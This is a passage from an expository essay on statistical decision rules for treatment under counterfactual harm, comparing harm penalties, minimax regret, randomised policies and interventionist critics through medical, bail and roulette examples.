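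Corollary 3.3 of Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the same answer. Because p0 + p1 is above 1 and treatment improves survival, the relevant condition is p1 ≥ 2u_g/(u_g + u_l) × p0 + (u_l − u_g)/(u_g + u_l). With u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ, this becomes p1 ≥ (2p0 + λ)/(2 + λ). Putting in the survival rates gives 0.8 ≥ (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which holds exactly when λ is at most 3.

Whenever a treatment raises survival, L is zero and the midpoint is half of U. Minimax regret is then the same as the never-treat rule with half the harm aversion, so the treatment must multiply survival, or divide mortality, by 1 + λ/2 instead of 1 + λ. This is less strict, but the rule still favours the default at any positive λ. If untreated survival is 50%, a treatment would have to raise it to about 91.7% at λ = 10 and 99.0% at λ = 100, compared with 95.5% and 99.5% under the never-treat rule.

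The remaining pull towards inaction comes from the utilities, as it does for the oracle. Regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, but λ still makes a death caused by treatment worse than a death that treatment would have prevented. Minimax regret also doesn't settle the dispute over which default to use, because it still measures harm against the chosen default.

The hospital gives up the guarantee that made the upper bound attractive. At λ = 2, it wants at least three units of benefit for each unit of harm. If treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, it saves 50%, a ratio of 2.5. Under minimax regret, the hospital accepts the treatment anyway, because the loss in that case is 0.1, while withholding a harmless treatment would lose 0.3. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, a 2026 defence of minimax regret, argues that treating the two errors symmetrically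 is right for medicine, because regret weights each error by its probability and the welfare it would lose.

### Whether the midpoint is reasonable

The midpoint balances two extreme models, one in which the treatment harms nobody and one in which it kills as many patients as the data permit. The derivation gives no reason to treat it as a moderate guess at the true harm. Opocher reports that critics often object to minimax methods because the worst cases behind them are implausible, and suggests restricting the search to possibilities the data leave open. That restriction alone would not help in the treatment example, because both extremes fit even unlimited trial data.

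For treatment 2, the midpoint happens to equal the 10% harm in Richens and colleagues' model. In the bail example it is well below what independence would imply. The harm bounds there are 0 and 1/7, so minimax regret accepts bail up to λ = 1/3, whereas somebody who assumed independence would stop at 1/5. A judge who uses minimax regret may therefore be less cautious than one who makes an ordinary guess. (At λ = 1, both still choose release.)

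When data are less informative than a trial's, minimax regret can favour the option that people have tried least. Manski describes his and Daniel Nagin's analysis of young offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, of whom 23% committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% whom they did not confine, 41% committed none. Manski and Nagin assumed nothing about how either group would have fared under the other sentence. The largest possible regret is then 0.45 for confining everybody and 0.55 for confining nobody, so minimax regret favours confinement, even though the confined offenders reoffended more often.

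The regret rule favours confinement because judges had rarely used it. The data cannot rule out that confinement would have kept all of the other 89% from reoffending, in which case confining nobody would be a very large mistake. Someone who believed that judges had sentenced at random would choose no confinement. Measuring regret can therefore introduce a pull away from current practice, not merely remove a bias towards it. Here, that would mean depriving young people of their liberty on the basis of an outcome that nobody had observed.

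### Outcomes with more than two grades

Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, extend the midpoint rule to outcomes that have an order but no natural numerical scale, such as health rated from "poor" to "excellent". With five grades there are 25 pairs of potential outcomes, and a decision-maker could hardly assign a utility to each. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only two groups: people whose outcome is strictly better with treatment, and everyone else.

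Suppose treatment brings a gain of g to a person who benefits and a loss of l to a person who does not. Treating is worthwhile if the share who benefit is above l/(g + l). A trial gives only bounds on that share, and the minimax regret rule is to treat if the midpoint of the bounds exceeds this threshold.

With two grades, treatments 1 and 2 each benefit between 30% and 50% of patients, so the midpoint is 40%. If g and l are equal, the threshold is 50% and the rule rejects both treatments, although each raises survival by 30 percentage points. It rejects them because "everyone else" includes patients the treatment doesn't affect. In Richens and colleagues' model, treatment 1 harms nobody, but 70% of patients live or die regardless of it, and the rule subtracts l for each of them. That makes sense if treatment is expensive or unpleasant. But the rule is a poor substitute for the harm penalty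 as a way to express "first, do no harm", because the harm penalty applies only to patients who end up worse off.

As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 8,319 American workers with retirement accounts, asking whether having an account through one's main employer improves self-rated health. The answer depended heavily on the weights. Their preferred method assigned such accounts to about 80% of workers when the threshold was 25%, but to only half when it was 30%. A small change in how bad it is to treat someone who does not benefit can therefore reverse the recommendation for many people, even with the same data and criterion.

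### Adding a second treatment

So far the hospital has compared one treatment with none. If both treatments are available, minimax regret gives a different answer, even though the two have the same survival rate.

With λ = 2, a treatment is worth 0.3 more than no treatment if it harms nobody and 0.1 less if it harms 20% of patients. If only treatment 1 is available, treating can fall short by at most 0.1 and not treating by at most 0.3, so the hospital treats. If treatment 2 is also available, treatment 1 can fall short of it by 0.4, because the trial data allow a model in which treatment 1 harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. Treatment 2 can likewise fall short of treatment 1 by 0.4.

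| Option | Largest regret without treatment 2 | Largest regret with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 2 | – | 0.4 |

The hospital stops using the first drug because a second has become available, and it does not use the second either. In general, the largest regret of each treatment rises to 0.2λ, while that of no treatment stays at 0.3. The hospital therefore treats only up to λ = 1.5, the same limit as under the never-treat rule, so switching to minimax regret no longer gains it anything.

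The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of reversal in 1954. He thought adding an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a principle known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The harm penalty satisfies this principle as long as the default stays the same, since the value of treatment 1 then depends only on treatment 1 and the default.

Manski notes that Chernoff did not explain why a reasonable criterion must obey the principle. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we can't soundly judge a criterion by such axioms without considering the context of the decision. Manski himself replies that a violation matters only if it reduces welfare, and that minimax regret never requires choosing a *dominated* option, one that is no better than some alternative in any state and worse in at least one.

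This is true of the example. Giving no treatment is not dominated, because at λ = 2 both treatments might do more harm than their benefits justify. But avoiding dominated rules is a low standard, since Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that *no* decision rule, however eccentric, is dominated in a broad class of problems like these. A better defence is that the second drug reveals a way in which choosing the first could be a mistake. Still, giving no treatment leaves half of the patients to die, and a doctor would struggle to explain to them why a second promising drug was a reason to withhold the first.

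### Treating some patients by lot

The hospital can reduce its largest regret further by treating only some of its patients, chosen at random. Suppose again that λ = 2 and only treatment 1 is available. If the hospital treats a share q of them, its regret is 0.3 × (1 − q) if the treatment is harmless and 0.1 × q if it does the most harm. The largest regret is lowest when these two are equal, at q = 0.75. It is then 0.075, compared with 0.1 for treating everyone.

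*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) gives the general formula. If the gain from treating lies between a negative number A and a positive number B, treating a share of B/(B − A) minimizes the largest regret, which is then lower than under any all-or-nothing rule. In the example, this share is 1.5/λ when λ is above 1.5.

| λ | Never-treat rule | Minimax regret, all or nothing | Minimax regret with a lottery |
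|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat all | Treat all | Treat all |
| 2 | Treat none | Treat all | Treat 75% |
| 3 | Treat none | Indifferent | Treat 50% |
| 4 | Treat none | Treat none | Treat 37.5% |
| 10 | Treat none | Treat none | Treat 15% |

The hospital never refuses to treat patients entirely, though it comes close at high values of λ. But at λ = 2, it treats fewer patients under the lottery than under the all-or-nothing rule.

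A lottery also fixes the problem caused by adding treatment 2. If the hospital gives each drug to half of its patients at λ = 2, its regret is largest when one drug is harmless and the other does the most harm. The average value of the two drugs is then 0.1, which is 0.2 less than the value of the better one. This maximum regret of 0.2 is lower than the 0.3 for no treatment, so the hospital treats everyone again. An even split has lower maximum regret than no treatment up to λ = 3.

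One objection to a lottery is that patients with the same characteristics can receive different recommendations, as Cui acknowledges. With the two drugs this seems tolerable, since every patient has an 80% chance of survival whichever drug she gets. When the lottery is between a drug and nothing, the winners have an 80% chance of survival and the losers have a 50% chance. The hospital can say that everyone had the same chance in the draw, but lotteries usually seem fair when something is scarce, and here there is enough of the drug for everyone.

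Cui compares the lottery to spreading money across several investments. The analogy suits a health authority, which is responsible for the total result and can limit its losses by spreading patients across options. It is less convincing to the individual patient, who gets only one option. The hospital also cannot justify the lottery as an experiment, because more trial data would not narrow the harm bounds.

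Montiel Olea and colleagues recognise that policymakers may be reluctant to expose only part of a population to a new policy. They also found that when there is sampling error and the data leave enough uncertainty about which policy is better, infinitely many rules can have the same smallest maximum regret, and some of them recommend giving the new policy to different shares of the population for the same data. They propose choosing the rule that randomises least often. This rule gives everyone the same treatment when the evidence clearly favours one policy and uses a lottery only when the estimate falls in a middle range.

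Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid lotteries by considering only policies that give the same decision to all patients of the same type. They note that a lottery could reduce regret but not the worst loss compared with always or never treating. A hospital that rules out lotteries as unfair has to accept the limits of the all-or-nothing rule, which are λ = 3 if it has one of the two drugs and λ = 1.5 if it has both.

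## The case for dropping counterfactual harm from decisions

Under minimax regret, a hospital still has to bound counterfactual harm. Some statisticians would leave that quantity out. They think a doctor should compare how patients fare under each action and ignore how the same patients would have fared under another.

### Harm to a patient and harm on average

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish counterfactual harm from *interventionist harm*. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if patients like her do worse on average with it than without it:

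E[U | treatment, l] < E[U | no treatment, l]

Here l stands for the patient's relevant features, meaning the largest set of features measured before treatment for which the doctor knows whether treatment raises or lowers average utility. An ideal trial gives the average utility with and without treatment, so the doctor doesn't need bounds.

Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither does interventionist harm, although treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. If a blood test could detect the allergy to treatment 2, giving the treatment to someone who had tested positive would be interventionist harm, because half of allergic patients survive without it and none survive with it. The definition covers only deaths that the doctor could have predicted from what she knew about the patient.

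Sarvet and Stensrud think this may be closer to medical ethics than the counterfactual definition is. They cite a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who say that when outcomes are uncertain, a doctor does wrong by departing from a "standard of due care". Doctors often accept that a new treatment meets that standard once trials show it is no worse than the old one. But two equally good treatments may each kill patients whom the other would have saved, and a doctor who prescribes either has still taken due care. So "harm" in "first, do no harm" cannot simply mean counterfactual harm. This argument is persuasive about when to blame a doctor, but less helpful to a doctor who wants to know whether one of two acceptable treatments is better.

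American malpractice cases depend on whether the patient would have been unharmed "but for" the doctor's actions. An interventionist can apply this test, even though it seems to favour the counterfactual definition, if a court must be certain of the answer. On one interpretation of the law it must, and a high probability is not enough. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a court can be certain only if patients like this one always survive without the treatment and always die with it, and both facts concern outcome frequencies. If courts accepted less than certainty, outcome frequencies would be enough to decide some cases but not others.

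An uncomfortable consequence of the interventionist definition is that a treatment can kill many patients without counting as harmful. Suppose a treatment saves half of all patients and kills another 49% who would have lived. Survival rises from 50% to 51%, so the treatment does no interventionist harm. An interventionist can answer that a trial could not distinguish this treatment from one that saved 1% and killed nobody, and that doctors would stop treating the 49% if they learned to recognise them. But until then, she has to regard the two treatments as equally good.

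### Comparing recoveries

Without a harm penalty, the choice of default no longer matters, because changing it shifts every action's value by the same amount. The three hospitals that chose differently because they had different defaults would now agree that each treatment is worth 0.8 and no treatment is worth 0.5. All three would treat, but they would be indifferent between the two drugs, so they would lose the preference for treatment 1 that motivated the harm measure.

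Dawid and Senn (2023) would drop counterfactual harm from decisions. Their paper, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, responds to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2023), which proposes weighing the probability that a treatment benefits a patient against the probability that it harms her. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided".

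Dawid and Senn's simplest argument is that treating whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery leads to the most recoveries possible with the information available, so any rule that sometimes decides differently leads to fewer. In one example, 49% of men recover with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment benefits 49% of the men and harms 21%. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit (λ = 2) leaves them untreated, because 3 × 0.21 is more than 0.49, and only 21% recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. The doctor here knows exactly how many men the treatment harms, so their objection applies to the harm penalty itself, not just to assuming the worst.

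Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about deaths. Ben-Michael and colleagues had shown that maximising a counterfactual utility amounts to minimising deaths subject to limits on how many patients fall into certain groups. An interventionist minimises deaths without those limits, so "in general, more people will die" under the counterfactual rule. Defenders of the penalty must accept this and can only argue that some deaths are worse than others, and that avoiding the worse ones justifies a higher total.

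Dawid and Senn also argue that guessing at potential outcomes is pointless. If a doctor knows how recovery depends on some trait but not whether her patient has it, she should average over the possibilities, which gives the overall recovery rate. They treat a patient's pair of potential outcomes as one more unknown trait. Averaging over it gives the share who benefit minus the share who are harmed, which is the difference in recovery rates that the doctor already had. But this works only if harm and benefit have equal weight, so the argument will persuade only people who already reject giving harm extra weight.

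Sarvet and Stensrud's deeper objection is that potential outcomes may not exist. They argue that it makes sense to say what would have happened to a patient only if the present state of the universe fixes its whole future. Even then, nobody has the information needed to work it out. They are concerned about what this means for public policy. Patients almost never learn which group they belonged to, so they cannot know how well a decision turned out by the standard used to make it, and nobody can compare policies by direct observation. A government that adopts a counterfactual rule also imposes a contestable metaphysical view on everyone. However, Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach.

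They also object that when the data only bound the harm, the decision-maker has to choose how to deal with the uncertainty, and larger trials do not make the different methods agree. In the earlier examples, at λ = 2 and with only treatment 1 available, the never-treat rule treats nobody, minimax regret treats everybody, and minimax regret with a lottery treats 75%. An interventionist would use the same trial to treat everybody, without having to choose a method.

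### Two groups with the same recovery rates

In their best reply, Mueller and Pearl compare the men in the example with a group of women. Recovery rates in the trial are the same for both groups, 49% with treatment and 21% without. Using further data on what happens when patients choose for themselves, they calculate that the treatment harms 21% of the men but none of the women. As Dawid and Senn describe Mueller and Pearl's view, the ideal would be to treat exactly those patients who recover only with treatment, because treatment is wasted on patients it does not affect and harms those who would have recovered only without it.

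Dawid and Senn would treat everyone in both groups, since treatment raises recovery by 28 percentage points in each. Someone who cares about harm may agree with them and still want to know how many patients treatment harms in each group. If there were only enough of the drug for one group, the number of recoveries would be the same whichever group received it, but giving it to the women would avoid harming 21 patients in every hundred.

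However, Mueller and Pearl's approach usually gives only bounds on the probabilities of benefit and harm, even with the further data. The example is one of the special cases in which these probabilities are known exactly. With a trial alone, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 21% in both groups.

Mueller and Pearl also objected to the suggestion that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals altogether. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, and that people who use either will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". The decisions match when harm and benefit have equal weight, because a treatment that helps more patients than it harms raises the recovery rate. Sarvet and Stensrud acknowledge that the two approaches can recommend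 different treatments when the weights are unequal, as they do for the men.

### Choosing a gun

The best-known example against the harm penalty involves Russian roulette. *The Application Matters*, a May 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives a simple version. (The post is evidently by Jonas Mikhaeil, who wrote *Russian roulette* (2024) with Gelman, since it describes the example as joint work with "Andrew".) A player has a gun with six chambers, one loaded, and may switch to a gun with seven chambers, one loaded, which lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

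If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, 42 typical players divide as follows:

| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30 |
| Dies | Lives | 6 |
| Lives | Dies | 5 |
| Dies | Dies | 1 |

Switching saves a player with probability 6/42 and kills one who would have lived with probability 5/42. If a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused counts as −2, switching has an expected value of 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42. Under this rule, players therefore keep the deadlier gun, and 7,000 out of 42,000 die instead of 6,000.

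Harm counts double here, so λ is 1, but any λ above 1/5 gives the same result. The refusal also depends on which gun the player starts with. If she already has the seven-chamber gun, switching to the other would save 5 players in 42 and kill 6, so the rule would not recommend switching for any positive λ.

Koch and colleagues reply with the bail example described earlier, where the probabilities are the same but a judge's preference for release seems reasonable. They conclude that the roulette example shows only that people do not hold this utility function when playing roulette. *The Application Matters* accepts that this limits what appeals to intuition can prove, but the judge may have another reason for her choice. Bail restricts the liberty of everybody who receives it, including those it does not cause to be rearrested. She could subtract a fixed amount for bail from an ordinary utility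 function and choose release without considering what would have happened to anyone.

The example seems absurd partly because whether a player survives a particular gun depends on the spin, not on any trait of hers, so it is odd to say that the new gun kills five players who were going to survive the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy in *Russian roulette* keeps the extra weight on harm but uses *stochastic* potential outcomes. Each gun then gives a player a probability of survival instead of a fixed outcome, and she compares the probabilities before applying the weights. The new gun raises her probability from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching benefits her and harms nobody.

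This approach could lead to either conclusion about treatment 2. If natural recovery and the allergic reaction were matters of luck, like the spin, the treatment would raise every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. If they are fixed traits, as in the model of Richens and colleagues, the treatment lowers the chance from 100% to zero for a patient who is both robust and allergic. The trial results are the same in both cases.

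Koch and colleagues found two problems with the remedy. First, a utility function for definite outcomes does not determine how to value probabilities. One way of extending the function favours the seven-chamber gun by 0.5, while another, which agrees with it whenever the outcomes are certain, favours the six-chamber gun by 1/21. Second, under mild conditions, each extension recommends the same choice between two options as some rule that ignores counterfactuals. In the roulette example, Gelman and Mikhaeil's version chooses the gun with the higher survival rate, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects the choice.

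In *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil thinks that statisticians should estimate benefits and risks, leave the trade-off to patients and their doctors, and put more effort into reducing inequalities in health care. He does not conclude that doctors should maximise survival. He notes that the phrase "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and cites a paper by Cedric Smith that traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. A Hippocratic text does tell doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil interprets as a commitment to respect each patient rather than a constraint on an optimisation problem.

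Deciding by the patient's values would replace both sides' formulas, but patients may care about counterfactual harm. A patient who dreads being killed by a drug more than dying of her disease could give harm extra weight, and a doctor who respected her values would have to take that into account.

### Three treatments in a circle

Roulette and the earlier treatment examples have only two outcomes, life and death. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (December 2025), Sawant and Stensrud describe a problem that appears when there are more than two. They measure both kinds of harm against the standard of care, and say that a treatment causes counterfactual harm if any patient would have a worse outcome on it than on the standard of care.

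Their invented example concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. There are six possible outcomes, numbered from worst to best:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
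| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A doctor switches treatments if at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. She first compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. The half who recover do better than they could have without treatment. Up to another sixth do better because they develop resistant tuberculosis when they would otherwise have died. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit, so she switches to strong antibiotics.

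Next she compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Weak antibiotics are better for the half of patients who would get the most resistant form on strong ones, and may be better for up to another sixth, who would otherwise recover with side effects. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients again benefit from switching, so she switches. Finally, she compares weak antibiotics with no treatment. Weak antibiotics are better only for patients who would die untreated or who recover fully with them, at most a third of the total. The other 2/3 to 5/6 would do better untreated, so the doctor stops treatment, which returns her to the option she started with.

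An ordering with such a circle in it is *intransitive*. The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose and ignores by how much. Surviving with resistant tuberculosis instead of dying counts the same as avoiding some side effects. With only two outcomes, every gain is the same size, and the share of patients who benefit minus the share who are harmed equals the difference between the two treatments' survival rates. Ranking treatments this way cannot produce a circle, because each has a single survival rate. With graded outcomes, the subtraction no longer gives the difference between two such scores, one for each treatment, so a circle can arise.

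Expected utility gives each treatment its own number. If the utilities are the outcomes' ranks, 1 to 6, all three options are worth 3.5 and the doctor is indifferent. Utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 put strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable utilities could produce any order. An interventionist therefore avoids the circular ranking, but someone must first decide how bad each outcome is.

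The example is a weaker objection to the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues than it may appear, because their measure does include the size of each loss. Suppose that the doctor switches only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the harm. Harm cannot be negative, so every switch raises expected utility, and no series of switches can take her back to where she began. The same is true if she uses worst-case harm. With the utilities 1 to 6, she would keep whichever option she started with, since every option has an expected utility of 3.5 and every switch would harm somebody.

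Koch and colleagues answer that the doctor should compare all her options together rather than in pairs. If she has three options, she can give each a value that takes account of a patient's outcomes under all three, and the resulting order will be transitive. They concede that pairwise choices can be intransitive if one looks only at the outcomes that occur. With their method, they add, her preference between two treatments may depend on which others exist, even if she is not allowed to choose them.

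### When the environment changes

Richens and colleagues argue against every rule that uses only outcomes. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Taking such an action is needless on any view that gives harm some extra weight. An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility never takes a strictly harmful action, because the other action scores higher.

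Suppose an agent maximises the average of a score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the context and the outcome but not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues' theorem states that, for any such J, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that can make maximising J mean taking a strictly harmful action, even if the agent learns the new outcome frequencies. The theorem applies when the person's utility depends enough on outcomes that, for the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Richens and colleagues are concerned with AI systems, which usually learn from scores of this kind, including scores based on human feedback.

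For example, a designer could try to make the agent prefer treatment 1 by subtracting 0.1 for every death after treatment 2. Treatment 1 would then be worth 0.8 and treatment 2 would be worth 0.78, so the agent would choose treatment 1. But suppose that treatment 1 now caused the allergic reaction and treatment 2 harmed nobody, with survival on each still at 80%. The agent would see the same frequencies and choose treatment 1 again, although it was now the harmful one. Even if treatment 2 had a survival rate of 81%, it would be worth only about 0.79, so the agent would choose the drug that saved fewer people and harmed more.

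The theorem has an unstated exception. An agent whose objective scores only whether it has kept the default action will always keep it. The default has zero harm and no action can have less, so it cannot be strictly harmful. An agent can therefore be safe by this standard if it never acts.

The theorem is also weaker against Dawid and Senn than against the designer in this example. No action can have more expected utility than the one that maximises it, so someone who maximises expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie exactly for the highest expected utility, as treatments 1 and 2 do. If she knew which treatment was less harmful, she could use harm to break the tie without giving up any recoveries.

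That condition is a problem for the worst-case rule too. Swapping the drugs leaves the trial data unchanged, so the rule cannot distinguish between the drugs, and a hospital that treats may pick the harmful one. Knowledge of the causal model protects an agent from strictly harmful actions, but a worst-case rule is meant for people who lack that knowledge.

Richens and colleagues state that the result concerns harm as the counterfactual comparative account defines it. An interventionist would say that nobody in the example was harmed, since both treatments raise survival by the same amount. The theorem shows that outcome frequencies cannot reliably guide someone who wants to avoid counterfactual harm, but it gives no reason to want this. Richens and colleagues also accept that a score based on outcomes can favour the right action in a particular environment, as long as the score's designer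 knows about that action in advance.

### Counterfactual utilities that a trial can evaluate

Some utilities that depend on unchosen actions can still be evaluated. Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that data without hidden confounding determine the expected value of such a utility if and only if it is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

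Suppose a hospital with both treatments wants to discourage doctors from leaving patients untreated when a good drug is available. It could reduce the value of "no treatment" by half of treatment 1's survival rate. No treatment would then have a value of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and less if treatment 1 improved. An improvement in treatment 1 would therefore change how no treatment compares with treatment 2, which can't happen with an ordinary utility because it depends only on the chosen action and its outcome. Yet the hospital needs only survival rates to calculate the penalty.

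As noted earlier, however, no additive utility can express harm. For a choice between two actions, additivity is equivalent to *gain equality*, a condition Sarvet and Stensrud describe. It requires that the value of treating a patient whom treatment saves plus the value of treating one whom it kills equal the value of treating a patient who would live either way plus the value of treating one who would die either way. With a harm penalty λ, the first sum is 1 − (1 + λ) = −λ and the second is zero, so the condition holds only if λ is zero.

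In their reply, Koch and Imai therefore concede the critics' main practical point. A decision-maker can consider how well patients would do on average under other actions, but not whether a particular patient would have lived. When there are only two actions, even considering those averages adds nothing, because every additive utility ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility.

### Which axiom the critics need

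*Russian roulette* also claims that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the usual standard of rational choice under risk. The axioms require that a person can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences are transitive, and that they respond consistently and continuously when she mixes lotteries.

Koch and colleagues answer by redefining the prizes in the lotteries. In an ordinary lottery, the prizes are outcomes, such as living or dying. In theirs, a prize includes the action taken and the patient's outcome under every available action, so "died on treatment 2 but would have lived without it" is a different prize from "died on treatment 2 and would have died anyway". They show that preferences over these richer lotteries satisfy the axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. By this standard,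 a harm-averse doctor is therefore not irrational for distinguishing between deaths that her critics count as the same.

The critics' position requires a further axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Under this axiom, a person must be indifferent between two situations with the same action, the same kind of patients and the same frequencies of actual outcomes. Suppose 80% of patients given treatment 2 survive in each of two hospitals. In the first hospital, the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, while in the second it kills 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The axiom requires indifference between the hospitals, but anyone with a positive λ prefers the first.

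A weaker axiom leads to additive utilities. It requires indifference between two cases only if each action, including those not taken, has the same outcome frequencies in both cases. The two hospitals also meet this condition, since survival without treatment is 50% in both. A harm-averse doctor therefore has to reject the weaker axiom too.

There is some evidence that people care about what they would otherwise have had. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices. Koch and colleagues explain them with a utility that includes regret at missing a better result. But the experiment supports such a utility only as a description of behaviour, and many people regard the pattern as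 a mistake.

Koch and colleagues concede that preferences like these can violate the axioms when the axioms are applied only to actual outcomes, as the critics had applied them. They also don't claim that doctors ought to care about counterfactual harm. In their view, the decision-maker chooses the utility function and the statistician works out what follows from it. This defends the harm-averse doctor against the charge of incoherence, but she still can't tell from trial results which of the two hospitals she is working in, because the results would be the same in both. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that using bounds instead may be too conservative or may produce no recommendation.

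## Whether more information can end the refusal

A hospital that uses a harm penalty refuses a treatment when λ times the worst-case harm exceeds the gain in survival. If the default and λ stay the same, the refusal ends only when the worst-case harm falls to the gain divided by λ. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival by 30 percentage points, so their worst-case harm would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.15 at λ = 2, and to 0.03 at λ = 10. A larger trial cannot lower it that far, so the hospital needs to make an assumption about its patients or collect another kind of data.

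### Assuming that nobody ends up worse off

The most powerful assumption is *monotonicity*, that the action leaves nobody worse off than the default. The harm is then zero, so the penalty disappears and the rule accepts any treatment that raises survival, whatever λ is. In the model of Richens and colleagues, treatment 1 satisfies monotonicity and treatment 2 violates it.

Trial data can refute monotonicity, because a treatment that lowers survival must harm somebody. A fall in survival within one recognisable group refutes it even when average survival rises.

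Kallus found such a case in data from a French experiment on job counselling. Moving unemployed people from a private programme to a public one would slightly raise the share who found work within six months, so the averages gave no sign of harm. But when he used the information recorded about each person beforehand, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work under the private programme would therefore stay unemployed under the public one.

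Trial results cannot always confirm monotonicity. Treatments 1 and 2 have identical results, but only one of them is monotone. The data can establish that a treatment harms nobody only when no one survives without it or everyone survives with it. In any other case, a doctor who assumes monotonicity needs a reason from outside the trial, such as knowledge of how the drug works. If that reason is wrong, the rule ignores the harm she adopted it to avoid.

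Monotonicity also leaves the benefit uncertain if there has been no trial. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example that uses observational records of job training and assumes that training never keeps anyone out of a job they would otherwise have had. The share of people who would be employed if everyone were trained could still be anything from 0.557 to 0.857.

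### Separating patients by their prospects

A hospital can often do better without any untestable assumption by looking at patient characteristics. Suppose that half of its patients have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form, and that the trial reports survival for each:

| Patients | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Gain | Worst-case harm | Largest λ at which the rule treats |
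|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild form | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Severe form | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| All, not separated | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

The average worst-case harm of the two groups is 0.075, well below the 0.2 for all patients together. Before the hospital separated the groups, the 20% who die on the treatment could all have been among the 50% who would have lived without it. Now the hospital knows that most of these deaths occur among severe cases, few of whom would have lived without the treatment. At λ = 2 it treats the severe cases, and 77.5% of all patients survive, up from 50% when it treated nobody.

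The mild cases are worse off than before if λ is between 1 and 1.5. The hospital used to treat them along with everybody else but now refuses, because a gain of 5 points does not justify a possible harm of 5 points. More information can therefore cause a refusal as well as end one.

Separating patients never raises the average worst-case harm, but it does not always lower it. Suppose that treatment raises survival from 40% to 70% in one group and from 60% to 90% in the other. The worst-case harms are 0.3 and 0.1, which still average 0.2. The average is unchanged because the share who die on the treatment sets the worst-case harm in both groups. It falls only if that share sets the worst-case harm in one group and the share who survive without treatment sets it in another, as with the mild and severe cases.

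Kallus proves that calculating limits on the share harmed for each type of patient, then averaging them, gives the tightest limits the data allow. He assumes that outcomes are either good or bad, and that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment was unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A randomised trial ensures the second assumption. In his simulation, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 when the characteristics predicted nothing. As they became more predictive, the upper limit fell towards 0.25 and the lower limit rose towards it, so better data also showed that the treatment harmed about a quarter of the population.

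Patient characteristics narrow the limits to a single value only if they predict with certainty how each type of patient would fare under at least one of the two actions. Real records rarely allow predictions that are close to certain, and in the French study the characteristics narrowed the limits only somewhat.

### What patients choose for themselves

Patients' own choices can serve as a further characteristic. Suppose that outside the trial, half of all patients take treatment 1. Of those who take it, 65% survive, compared with 90% of those who decline it. These records alone make the treatment look dangerous, but the trial shows that it isn't. Together, the two sources provide more information than either alone.

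If everybody took the treatment, 80% would survive. Of the half who choose it, 65% survive, so 95% of the half who decline it would have to survive if treated for the average to be 80%. If nobody took it, 50% would survive. Of those who decline it, 90% survive, so only 10% of those who choose it would survive without it. These are the same figures as for the mild and severe cases, and the worst-case harm again falls from 0.2 to 0.075. A hospital that had to treat everybody or nobody would now treat everybody for values of λ up to 4 instead of 1.5.

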